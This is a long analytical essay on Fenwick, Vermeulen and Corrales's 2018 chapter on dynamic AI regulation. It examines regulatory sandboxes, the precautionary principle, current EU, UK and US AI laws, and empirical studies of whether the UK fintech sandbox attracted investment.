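# Mark Fenwick, Erik Vermeulen and Marcelo Corrales on business and regulatory responses to artificial intelligence

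## The 2018 chapter and the problem it addresses

*Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a book chapter by the legal scholars Mark Fenwick, Erik Vermeulen and Marcelo Corrales about how companies and governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its examples come from fintech, the use of new technology to provide financial services such as online lending or automated investment advice. The chapter is for businesses that want to adopt AI and for regulators who hope AI companies will bring growth to their region.

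Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales argue that two strategies serve these readers better than either strict control in advance or irresponsible deregulation. The first is dynamic regulation, in which regulators expect to revise rules as they learn from firms, data and experience. Its main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. The second, which they consider a neglected part of an innovation ecosystem, is partnership between established corporations and AI startups. Such an ecosystem is the network of startups, corporations, investors, universities and public bodies from which new businesses grow. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales expect the two strategies to reinforce each other. A more active regulator attracts investment, which helps the ecosystem grow and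 shows outsiders that it works, and this attracts more investment. They think a place that starts this cycle has an advantage in becoming a regional hub for AI.

Springer published the chapter in *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law*, a volume that Corrales and Fenwick edited with Nikolaus Forgó. Fenwick and Vermeulen had discussed some of the same topics in 2017, in a five-page article on AI in fintech for the magazine *Japan Spotlight*. In July 2024 the text appeared again on the preprint server arXiv, with about a dozen more references, all to works that Corrales wrote, co-wrote or edited and none later than 2019. The text still describes AI as it stood in 2018, so it is not a response to ChatGPT and its successors, though a reader who finds the arXiv version first could easily take it for one.

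All three authors came to AI from the law of business and technology. Fenwick is a professor of international business law at Kyushu University in Japan, where he also works on corporate crime and compliance. Vermeulen is a professor of business and financial law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. According to the European Corporate Governance Institute's profile, *Professor Erik P.M. Vermeulen*, he was also head of governance and a vice-president at Philips Lighting, now Signify. This background is relevant because he and his co-authors give large corporations a central part in building AI ecosystems. Corrales, who now publishes as Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, took his doctorate at Kyushu in 2017 and wrote the chapter while affiliated with the Universidad Politécnica y Artística del Paraguay. He is now an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen, where he works on data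 protection and biomedical innovation.

### The "AI challenge"

The authors divide what they call the "AI challenge" into disrupted business models, rising investment and acquisitions, and radical uncertainty.

The disruption is hardest on incumbents, the companies already established in a market. Large firms often know they have to engage with AI, robotics and automation, and they have the money to do it. But many are still organized in the hierarchical, formal and closed way typical of the twentieth century, and the authors think such firms cannot make bold decisions fast enough.

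The problem was more urgent because companies were buying AI startups in growing numbers, and a firm that waited could find that a rival already owned the team it needed. Most of the recently acquired startups were based outside Silicon Valley, and according to the data company CB Insights, only 46% had received venture capital (investment in young companies in exchange for part ownership). The authors infer that a shortage of venture capital may not be what holds other regions back. This inference is loose because the figures leave out startups that ran out of money before finding a buyer.

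The argument about regulation depends mainly on radical uncertainty, which differs from risk. A bank with twenty years of records on car loans faces risk. It knows how a loan can end and roughly how often each outcome has happened, so it can set an interest rate to match. Suppose the bank now hands its lending decisions to a system that learns from every applicant, and most of its competitors buy the same system. Applicants may discover which phrases get a loan approved. All the banks may turn away the same people in the same week. Nobody can list everything else that might happen, and without a complete list the bank can't assign probabilities that add up to one.

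A regulator who faces risk can weigh expected costs against expected benefits. Under radical uncertainty regulators can't make that calculation, and Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales think they then feel forced to choose between reckless action, meaning regulation without enough facts, and paralysis. Regulators usually choose caution, which protects whoever is already in the market and delays new technology from reaching customers. The chapter's warning examples are nuclear energy and genetically modified food, where the debate about oversight became highly polarised.

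The diagnosis fits some uses of AI much better than others. A lender can measure how often a scoring model approves loans that later go bad, and a regulator can limit that error rate with an ordinary rule. Provisional rules are most useful where outcomes are uncertain. Fenwick and colleagues stress AI's breadth and uncertain future, but they do not distinguish the uses regulators can already measure from those they can't.

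### Four types of AI

How far the problem extends depends on what counts as AI. The authors want a broad definition, because a narrow one breeds complacency. A bank that reserves the word for thinking robots can tell itself that the whole subject lies in the future, while software already screens its loan applications. To cover the field they use a scale of four types:

- **Type 1, reactive.** The system responds to the situation in front of it and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, and AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go.
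- **Type 2, limited memory.** The system uses some information about the recent past. A self-driving car has to watch other cars for several moments to judge their speed, and it adds what it observes to a built-in picture of lanes and traffic lights.
- **Type 3, theory of mind.** The system would grasp that people have thoughts and emotions that affect what they do, and would adjust its own behaviour accordingly.
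- **Type 4, self-aware.** The system would be conscious of itself. The authors also place superintelligence here, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level.

Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, had already set out the chapter's scale of four AI types in *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (Robohub, 2016). The chapter's wording is nearly identical to his, and it also uses his examples of Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the self-driving car. Hintze does not appear in its reference list, so Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales may have taken the scale from another source.

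Hintze was answering a White House report that, in his view, focused on mainstream machine learning and dismissed his own branch of research, which uses methods inspired by Darwinian evolution to let machines build their own picture of the world. He therefore ranked systems by what they can represent: only the present moment, then a little of the past, then other minds, then themselves. This ranking makes sense as a research agenda, but a regulator needs to know other things, such as how much a system can do without supervision, what it has access to, and how bad a failure would be.

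Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define agents as systems that pursue complex goals on their own with little human supervision, and report that people already use them widely to produce software, conduct business and handle everyday tasks. The agents of late 2026 don't fit Type 2. Hintze's self-driving car doesn't retain its observations as experience, whereas a current agent can keep notes on what failed and use them to change its approach in a later session. The same agent can also repair a program and draft a contract, while Hintze's game-playing programs could do only the one task they were built for. It is hard to say whether such an agent belongs in Type 3. It can often work out from an email what the sender wants, but researchers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding another mind.

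Type 4 is more of a problem because it combines two properties that can exist separately. Hintze's fourth type was self-awareness alone, and Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales added superintelligence to it. But a system could outperform people at nearly every task without being conscious, and many animals are plausibly conscious without being especially clever. A reader who takes the scale literally will expect dangerous levels of ability only after machines become conscious, and will look for the wrong warning sign. The broad definition was meant to prevent much the same complacency.

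It would be unfair to blame Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales simply for failing to foresee agents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted six years later, sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses, which is a better principle for a regulator. Even so, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its drafters had conventional AI systems in mind and that the Act is now ill-suited to agents in several respects. This history counts against the 2018 chapter's typology, but it supports the chapter's premise that nobody can fix a lasting description of AI in advance and its advice to keep rules open to revision.

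Their view of timing is now as outdated as the scale. They remark that the "singularity", the point at which AI would improve itself faster than people could follow, seemed decades away. That was a reasonable view in 2018, and the White House report that Hintze criticised had also judged it unlikely that machines would show broadly applicable, human-level intelligence within 20 years. In December 2026, "decades" is a poor basis for planning. A singularity would require AI systems to speed up the development of their successors, and AI companies already use agents to write most of their code and do a growing part of their research. The chapter gave readers no reason to expect this so soon. How much it speeds up progress is still disputed, and it may never lead to a runaway process.

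### What the authors leave out

The chapter's opening summary describes regulators as people looking to use AI-related innovation to achieve regional economic growth, and its conclusion offers a credible chance of competing with Silicon Valley. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales treat the governance of AI mainly as a question of how a jurisdiction can get new products to market and attract the firms that make them. They describe the disadvantages of delay at length and give less attention to the harm AI might do. They do want innovation to be responsible, argue that technology which enters everyday life should be open to democratic supervision, and value sandboxes partly because a supervised trial yields data on risk.

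Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales offer no account of misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their designers did not intend, or of catastrophic misuse, such as an attacker using AI to develop a weapon. Gardhouse and colleagues name three problems that AI agents raise for the AI Act: failures when agents carry out tasks on their own, misuse by malicious actors, and unequal access to the economic opportunities that agents create. Only the last resembles anything in the 2018 argument.

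The gap affects the reasoning as well as the coverage. Revising rules in response to mistakes works when the mistakes are small enough to survive and show up early enough to correct. Fintech mostly meets that condition. If an automated adviser puts a few hundred customers into the wrong funds, the regulator can find them, order compensation and change the rule. Under radical uncertainty, however, regulators can't foresee every possible outcome, and some of those they miss may be irreversible. Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales use radical uncertainty to argue for flexible rules, but it can also support stricter control of the most capable systems. To block that conclusion, they would need to show that AI in general fails the way financial products do, and they don't try to.

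The goal of becoming a hub creates a second difficulty. The jurisdiction that hosts an AI company gains jobs and investment, but a dangerous system can cause harm anywhere. A government that judges its policy by the investment it attracts, as the authors do when they compare fintech funding across twelve jurisdictions, will miss harm that occurs abroad.

### The authors' later writing

Since 2023 the three have moved in somewhat different directions, and none of them has published a retraction or a direct sequel. Fenwick and Vermeulen have changed least. Fenwick, Vermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation Tomorrow*, still call the regulatory environment a significant obstacle to sustainable business ecosystems, although they complain that the law both fails to stop bad actors and distorts the incentives of good ones. In a 2024 article on the fashion industry, listed on Kyushu University's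 *FENWICK MARK* page, Fenwick and two co-authors argue that regulation, including AI regulation, weighs disproportionately on small firms and new designers, which they call the "tragic character" of contemporary compliance. A year later he was one of 20 contributors to a paper on AI agents that called for robust governance frameworks and transparent ways of assigning accountability, so he evidently recognises that autonomous systems raise problems beyond market entry. Vermeulen's recent work on AI, such as Vermeulen (2025) in *Lawyers, Law Schools, and Cyborgs*, leans towards the future of his own profession.

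Corrales has moved furthest from the 2018 thesis. In *From Regulation to Innovation*, an undated essay on healthcare written after the AI Act passed, Corrales Compagnucci welcomes the Act's risk categories, its human oversight requirement and its rule that high-risk systems pass compliance assessments before they reach the market. He also lists international standards for companies to follow and warns that proposed liability rules may leave patients without a remedy when an opaque medical system injures them. Assessment before sale is a form of advance control, which fits poorly with the 2018 thesis. He keeps a link to the older view by drawing on the information systems scholar Claudio Ciborra's idea that risk can both hinder and spur innovation. In the abstract for his 2025 lecture, *AI in Smart Healthcare*, he repeats the old complaint that innovation is outrunning regulation, but he now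 worries about privacy, accountability and trust, whereas in 2018 he and his co-authors worried about products arriving late.

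## Dynamic regulation and the regulatory sandbox

Fenwick and colleagues respond to radical uncertainty by recommending rules that regulators expect to change. Their argument for dynamic regulation has five steps:

1. Regulators lack settled facts about a new technology and its effects.
2. They therefore believe they must choose between recklessness and paralysis.
3. Caution usually wins and protects the status quo, because regulators tend to define success as avoiding catastrophe.
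4. Regulators can escape the choice by making provisional decisions and revising them as they learn.
5. Regulatory sandboxes put such decisions into practice, because a small supervised trial yields evidence for the next version of the rules.

Most of the chapter's ideas about dynamic regulation come from earlier work. The legal scholar Wulf Kaal wrote about the subject in 2013 and 2014, and the chapter cites him for the idea that regulators can keep up with an industry by gathering better information and using it to update the rules. The idea of a provisional decision comes from the sociologist Michel Callon, who called it "measured action"; the chapter also uses the term "measured decision-making". Under this approach, a regulator consults experts and the public, takes a limited step, and leaves room for later discoveries and claims. Callon thought people insist on final decisions mostly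 out of habit and convenience.

Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen had already combined these ideas in a 2017 article, *Regulation Tomorrow*, which shares its main title with the 2023 text. The 2018 chapter repeats part of the article's abstract almost word for word. The article makes three recommendations to regulators. They should use investment data as a guide to which technologies need attention and when, and they should offer at least a minimum sandbox. They should also prefer principles to detailed rules, since a duty to treat customers fairly still makes sense after the product changes. Investment data would have directed regulators to AI early, but it only shows where people expect profit, so it can miss some of the worst uses of a technology because they attract no investors.

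The weakest step is the choice between recklessness and paralysis, because Fenwick and colleagues define it in two conflicting ways. In one passage, recklessness means deregulation or no regulation, and paralysis means regulation heavy enough to hurt innovation. In another, recklessness means regulating without enough facts, and paralysis means doing nothing. But doing nothing protects incumbents only where the law already keeps newcomers out, as in finance, where a firm usually needs a licence to give investment advice and an inactive regulator keeps it waiting. A company launching a general-purpose chatbot in 2018 needed nobody's permission in most countries, so an inactive regulator let it go ahead. The complaint that caution delays new technology is much stronger for licensed industries than for AI in general.

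### How the UK sandbox works

Most sandboxes are modelled on the one run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets in the United Kingdom. The FCA set out its plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) and opened applications in June 2016.

One example is a firm whose software recommends investments. The firm first sends the FCA a testing proposal, which must meet five criteria. The product must serve the financial industry, differ significantly from what is already on offer and promise an identifiable benefit to consumers. The firm must also show that it needs a live test and has studied the rules and risks. If the FCA accepts the proposal, it assigns a case officer, who works out with the firm how the test will run, what counts as success, what the firm must report and how to protect customers. For the investment software, the FCA suggested that human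 advisers check each recommendation before any trade goes through.

The firm then runs the test under the FCA's supervision and writes a final report. After the FCA reviews the report, the firm decides whether to offer the product more widely, at which point it must meet the full requirements. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the sandbox supported 50 firms from 146 applications in its first two cohorts.

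The chapter lists three default parameters for a sandbox test: a duration of three to six months, enough customers to produce statistically useful data, and prior disclosure to those customers. The first two match the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, which also strictly limit the size of a test and require an exit strategy. The third is weaker in practice than the chapter suggests, because the FCA requires disclosure only to sophisticated customers who take part under "informed consent", which means they have agreed to limit their claims for compensation. Telling ordinary retail customers that they are in a test is a possible extra safeguard, though they keep their right to complain to the ombudsman and their access to the compensation scheme.

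Fenwick and colleagues also describe the sandbox as a "deregulated space", which overstates what the FCA could offer. A new firm still had to obtain authorisation, though this was restricted and its requirements were scaled to the test. An authorised firm could ask for individual guidance, or for a letter in which the FCA promised not to take enforcement action over the test. The FCA could waive its own rules only if statutory conditions were met, and it could not waive rules that came from EU law.

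Several of these tools are also used outside sandboxes, so a sandbox is easy to confuse with other regulatory approaches. An exemption frees everyone who fits a description from a rule. Guidance explains how a rule applies without changing it. A safe harbour is a regulator's promise not to act against conduct within stated limits. Principles-based regulation sets an outcome for a whole industry and lets each firm decide how to reach it. A sandbox can combine all of these, but the regulator also chooses particular firms, sets an end date and collects results, without which the sandbox would do little more than favour those firms temporarily.

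The FCA justified its sandbox partly as a way to reduce regulatory uncertainty. Citing evidence from other industries, it estimated that such uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and lower a firm's valuation by about 15%. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the chapter's advice that regulators give up their "fixation on finality and legal certainty". A firm in a sandbox knows how it will be regulated for six months, but if every rule is always open to revision, the uncertainty that worried its investors returns when the test ends.

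### Signal, information and legitimacy

Banking and finance experts told Fenwick and colleagues that sandboxes were mostly a way for a country to advertise its openness to innovation. Regulators could usually exempt a firm without one, as Australia did with its fintech exemption. Fenwick and colleagues reply that a sandbox produces information about new technology, makes regulation more legitimate by opening it to democratic supervision, and, perhaps most importantly in their view, changes how incumbents think.

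The reply about information is the best of these. A regulator can't learn from reading what nervous first-time investors do when software advises them to sell, but might learn it from a live test. However, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), the legal scholar Hilary Allen's review of the first decade of sandboxes, cites a 2019 report by a United Nations office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, often more cheaply through an innovation office that advises firms. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would require.

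The claim about legitimacy is weaker. Callon's provisional decisions were supposed to involve the public, and Fenwick and colleagues call for consistent citizen involvement. Yet the FCA's procedure involves a firm and a case officer, and the chapter's own parameters require only that customers be informed, which gives them no say in which products the regulator admits or what it does with the results. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska reach a similar conclusion in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (2021), noting that the FCA let consumer groups and others comment on the sandbox, but only by invitation, at particular moments and after experts had designed it. A regulator could fix this by publishing test results and holding hearings before it changes a rule. The chapter proposes no such step, so its democratic argument supports a more participatory sandbox than the one it describes.

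### The case for strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the main view that Fenwick and colleagues argue against in the chapter. They take their definition of it from the legal scholar Noah Sachs and quote his remark that strong precaution makes a government body the gatekeeper for risk, but they do not mention that he was defending the principle.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) describes the strong principle as having two parts. When an activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, regulation should apply by default, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. Whoever wants to go ahead must then show that the risk is acceptable. The weak principle lets governments act before they have full proof but does not require them to, and it does not shift the burden of proof.

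Sachs's main argument is that the burden of proof determines who has a reason to look for danger. The US chemicals law of 1976 made the government prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance, and required no routine risk assessment. Decades later, the country still lacked basic toxicity data for most of the chemicals in toys, cookware and food packaging. A manufacturer that has to demonstrate safety must do the research before it can sell. Sachs also argues that those who want to market a potentially hazardous product have a moral duty to the public to do this work. He points out that requiring proof of safety is less unusual than its critics suggest, since the United States already approves new drugs this way.

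The best-known of those critics, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version is paralysing because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on a new medicine, for instance, harms the patients it would have saved. Sachs answers that the principle applies only to serious threats, that the default can be a warning label, a limit on use or a ban, and that a legislature can let a company proceed if it proves that the benefits outweigh the costs. This answers the charge of paralysis, but legislators must still make the hard decisions, such as how serious a threat must be.

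Sachs's defence of the precautionary principle directly challenges the chapter. He thinks strong precaution works best under pervasive uncertainty, when nobody knows how grave or frequent a harm might be, whereas Fenwick and colleagues conclude from the same uncertainty that rules should be looser. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Sachs does not want the principle applied everywhere. He suggests that liability and informed consent often suit discrete risks that affect few people, such as those in most fintech trials. The FCA's sandbox is also mildly precautionary, since a firm must make its case before it meets any customers. It also depends on a licensing system that already puts the burden on firms, because without one it would have few requirements to relax.

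### What critics have found

In *Sandbox Boundaries*, Allen (2019) accepted that relaxing consumer protections might be justifiable if regulators learned enough from the tests, but six years later Allen doubts that they do. Only firms that volunteer enter a sandbox, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't cover them. An agency that has picked a firm also wants it to succeed. It may adopt the firm's view of the market and hesitate to share what it learns with other regulators.

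Some of her evidence comes from the legal scholar Doug Sarro's study of Canadian securities regulators, who went on supervising crypto trading platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. A favourable but temporary rule can last because nobody is in a hurry to end it. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one or had already caused serious and public harm. This is awkward for dynamic regulation because the rules were provisional, as the theory recommends, but the regulators did not use the arrangement to anticipate problems.

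Sandboxes have had disappointing results elsewhere too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, which favours sandboxes, reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed its sandbox and no-action letters in 2022 and judged them ineffective. An international network of financial regulators tried cross-border tests. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment, two reached live testing, and no second round followed.

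Brown and Piroska have a different criticism, which they call "riskwashing" by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product by making it seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble a real assessment. They think sandboxes do this because a trial on a few selected customers can't show what happens when a whole market adopts the product. The dialogue between firm and regulator is also closed to outsiders, which makes it easy to present the risks selectively. The regulator also helps to shape the product during the test, although it is supposed to judge it.

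The point about scale is hard to answer. If one bank tests a lending system on 500 people, the trial will not show what happens when every bank uses it and they all refuse the same applicants. The other points depend more on how a regulator runs its scheme, since it could publish the results or have a separate team review them. Brown and Piroska also had limited evidence. The FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions, so they worked from public documents and secondary sources. They give good reasons to expect false reassurance, but they do not document a case in which sandbox approval misled customers about a product that later harmed them.

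Allen extends her criticism to AI. Her doubts about what generative AI can do are now dated, because they rest on examples from 2024 and early 2025, such as a model that miscounted the letters in a word. Her argument about learning still holds, because more capable technology does not make volunteers more representative or regulators more detached.

### AI sandboxes in current law

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or shared with other states. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Supporters of sandboxes had described them as faster than legislation, but the delay suggests that their speed depends on the authorities that have to staff them.

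The EU version waives much less than the word "sandbox" might suggest. A company agrees a plan with the authority, then develops, trains or tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. It then receives a report it can use to help show that the system complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face administrative fines for breaching the Act during the test. It remains liable for damage to others, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. Article 59 adds a narrow permission to reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest. This is supervised help with compliance, so Allen's complaint about sacrificed protections has less force here than against fintech sandboxes.

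Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023 created a sandbox before the Act had passed, so that companies could try to comply with the proposed requirements and the government could turn their experience into guidance. The 2018 chapter argued for similar feedback, but mainly as a way to find out which rules a regulator could relax, whereas Spain was testing how to apply strict ones.

British and American proposals are closer to the original idea. In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax selected rules for supervised trials in several sectors. A month earlier Senator Ted Cruz had introduced the SANDBOX Act in the US Congress, which would let AI companies request renewable two-year waivers or changes to federal rules. A renewable waiver risks the same problem Sarro found in Canada, and it becomes less like a test the longer it lasts.

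### A frontier model in a sandbox

A sandbox could work well for a hospital that wants to try an AI system for sorting referrals. The patients are known, doctors can check each decision, and the hospital can switch the system off. A sandbox is much less suitable for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything.

Suppose 5,000 customers each give a new model 100 tasks during a six-month trial, and the model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks. The trial has only about a 40% chance of revealing the fault. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. A larger trial would be more likely to find the fault but would also expose more people to it.

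The safeguards have a similar limit, because they are designed for cases where the people at risk have enrolled. An enrolled customer might use the model to attack a company outside the trial. Capping the number of customers does little to limit that damage, and the customer's right to compensation doesn't help the victim. The harm may also continue after the test ends. If someone steals the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, the regulator can't recover them by ending the test. Some risks also arise before there are any customers, while a company trains the model or uses it internally. A sandbox may still be useful for particular products built on a frontier model, provided that someone has examined the model itself by other means.

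### Other ways to regulate AI

Fenwick and colleagues present dynamic regulation as better than either strict advance control or irresponsible deregulation. Recent American laws fit neatly into none of the three. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

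None of these duties requires a company to get permission before a launch, and none relaxes an existing rule. They do give regulators a steady supply of information, which was the best argument for sandboxes, and it comes from every company covered instead of only from volunteers. A legislature can then tighten or loosen the law as reports come in. This is dynamic regulation without a sandbox, and it seems better suited to frontier AI. The main drawback is timing, since regulators receive an incident report only after the incident, and a published framework describes what a company intends to do without proving that it will.

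A government could go further by requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside AI companies and holding the power to block risky training. That power is advance control and resembles the gatekeeper that the chapter warned against. But each decision would apply to a particular training run and could change as evidence accumulated, so a policy can combine strong precaution with provisional decisions.

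Allen's objection to sandboxes would also apply to such a policy. Officials who decide whether a training run may proceed would depend heavily on what the company tells them, and a large company can afford assessments more easily than a new rival. Outside testers and resident evaluators would reduce the dependence on companies' accounts, provided that the companies neither choose nor pay them.

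## Whether proactive regulation attracts investment

Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales think dynamic regulation attracts investment, which matters to governments that want to host an AI hub. Their preliminary evidence is a small study of fintech in twelve jurisdictions. Later studies of regulatory sandboxes offer stronger evidence, although researchers disagree about which firms benefit.

### The twelve-jurisdiction study

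The study first sorts countries by how their regulators respond to fintech. Reactive jurisdictions do nothing or regulate it piecemeal, while proactive ones make it a strategic priority. Each class has subgroups:

| Class | Subgroup | What regulators do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | No response | Take no action and hold no discussion | None given |
| Reactive | Fragmented rules | Offer some firms partial relief, without an overall plan | Safe harbours from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
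| Proactive | Consultation | Publish papers and hold conferences | None given |
| Proactive | Guidance | Help firms find their way through existing rules | The plan by the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for a national fintech charter |
| Proactive | Experimentation | Run a regulatory sandbox | The FCA's sandbox |

Fenwick and colleagues then used figures from the data company PitchBook to calculate how fast the number of fintech companies receiving venture capital for the first time grew each year in each jurisdiction, in percentage terms, from 2014 to 2016. Interest in fintech was slowing in many places, but activity increased in six of the twelve jurisdictions in 2016. When they grouped the jurisdictions by regulatory approach, the reactive ones seemed to slow down, while those that offered guidance or a sandbox looked more attractive.

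Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales cautiously conclude that regulation affects both how much investors spend and where companies choose to start. The second claim goes beyond the data. A company that opened in 2013 and found its first venture investor in 2016 counts towards 2016, so the figures don't show where founders were choosing to set up that year.

### Problems with the comparison

The study has no control variables or significance tests, and with only twelve cases a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that six of the jurisdictions are proactive and six are reactive, that six of the twelve grow, and that regulation has no effect on which ones do. At least four of the six growing jurisdictions would still be proactive about 28% of the time.

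Percentage growth makes the problem worse when the starting numbers are small. In another invented example, 4 fintech companies in a small country received their first venture capital in 2015 and 7 did in 2016, compared with 200 and 220 in a large country. The number grew by 75% in the small country and 10% in the large one, though the increase was only three companies in the small country and 20 in the large one. If one of the small country's deals had closed in January 2017 instead of December 2016, its growth would have been 50%.

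Other differences between countries could also explain the result. *Funding for fintechs* (2021), a Bank for International Settlements study of 68 countries, found that countries 20 places apart in a ranking of innovation capacity differed in their ratio of fintech investment to GDP by about 80% of the average ratio. A country with strong research and deep financial markets will probably attract fintech money whatever its regulator does, and it may also be more likely to open a sandbox.

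The classification is hard to apply as well. Fenwick and colleagues use two US agencies to illustrate opposite classes and give no rule for countries whose agencies take different approaches, so any single label for the United States would be arbitrary. They also count consultation as proactive, while warning that it can be empty talk.

The FCA accepted its first sandbox cohort on 7 November 2016 (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, 2020), so sandbox tests can't explain most of that year's growth in the United Kingdom. The announcement might explain some of it, because the FCA had published its plan a year earlier and investors act on what they expect. But that would support the finance experts who told Fenwick and colleagues that a sandbox was mostly a signal.

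Causation could also run the other way. A regulator who uses investment data to set priorities, as the 2017 article *Regulation Tomorrow* advises, will become proactive where investment is already growing. That would produce the same correlation even if regulation attracted no investment.

### Evidence that the UK sandbox helped its participants

Data on individual firms provide a better test. Cornelli and colleagues followed fundraising by UK fintech firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. By then, the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five cohorts. The researchers excluded large companies and firms with incomplete records, which left 56 to analyse.

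Firms that enter a sandbox probably differ from firms that don't, so Cornelli and colleagues made two comparisons. First, they compared firms admitted earlier with firms admitted later. A firm admitted in November 2016 and one admitted in July 2018 both eventually satisfied the FCA, so the later firm's fundraising in 2017 gives some idea of how the earlier firm would have done that year without the sandbox. Second, they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintech firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the gender of the chief executive. In both comparisons, they measured how a firm's fundraising changed after entry, relative to the change among the comparison firms.

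The two methods produced almost the same results. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), repeats these findings and adds that entry improved firms' survival rates and increased their patenting.

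The change in probability is easier to interpret than the 15%. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and an increase from zero to $1 million can't be expressed as a percentage. The researchers therefore added one to every amount before taking the logarithm, but this makes the size of the effect depend on the unit. A firm that goes from zero to $1 million moves by 0.69 on this scale if the amounts are in millions of dollars, and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and the 15% isn't reliable enough for a finance ministry to use as a forecast.

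Cornelli and colleagues considered three reasons why entry might help a firm. It could bring publicity, act as a stamp of approval from the regulator, or provide a case officer who makes it cheaper to deal with the rules. Young and small firms gained most, as one would expect if investors were unsure about their quality. Firms also attracted more new investors. Those whose chief executives had a background in law or finance gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice helped the others.

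They conclude that publicity alone can't explain the results, but they concede in a footnote that publicity, too, might help small and little-known firms most. Their evidence therefore supports the value of regulatory advice better than it distinguishes the effect of approval from that of publicity.

The results on foreign investors are the most relevant to a government that wants a hub. The share of investors from the United States rose significantly after entry. The increase for foreign investors as a whole was also large, but not statistically significant.

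The gains were strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first year. They think this shows that investors were responding to the FCA's approval, because a firm's quality would have become apparent more gradually. But the timing could also reflect how prepared the firms were, since the FCA wanted applicants to have well-developed testing plans, and a firm that is ready to test a product is often ready to look for money too. Sandbox firms did not show an unusual rise in fundraising before they entered, but they could still have been planning their next round.

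### Evidence that other firms benefited more

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and saw less benefit to participants. They distinguished two reasons sandbox firms may do better. The sandbox may select good firms, which they call screening, or taking part may improve a firm's prospects, which they call momentum.

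Their fundraising sample paired each of 38 sandbox start-ups with a high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. About 13% of the counterparts raised money in a typical quarter, and the sandbox firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely to do so, which is evidence of screening. They found no evidence of momentum, because the estimated change after entry, a fall of 1.4 points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate sample of 46 pairs, based on annual reports, showed no clear growth in assets, liabilities or staff after entry.

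These results are too imprecise to contradict Cornelli and colleagues. The margin of error around the 1.4-point fall runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, which easily includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. When Hellmann and colleagues analysed only sandbox firms, staff numbers rose after entry, but the result was only weakly significant. Their study does not settle whether participants gained.

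Their more original finding concerns firms outside the sandbox. For each additional company that entered, the same industry had roughly 9% more new high-growth start-ups two quarters later and about 4% more companies raising capital after four quarters. They found no similar rise in the year before entry, which makes it less likely that the sandbox simply drew firms from industries that were already booming.

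Hellmann and colleagues suggest that other firms copy regulatory solutions. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the United Kingdom, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who later started a similar platform knew the regulator would probably accept this method.

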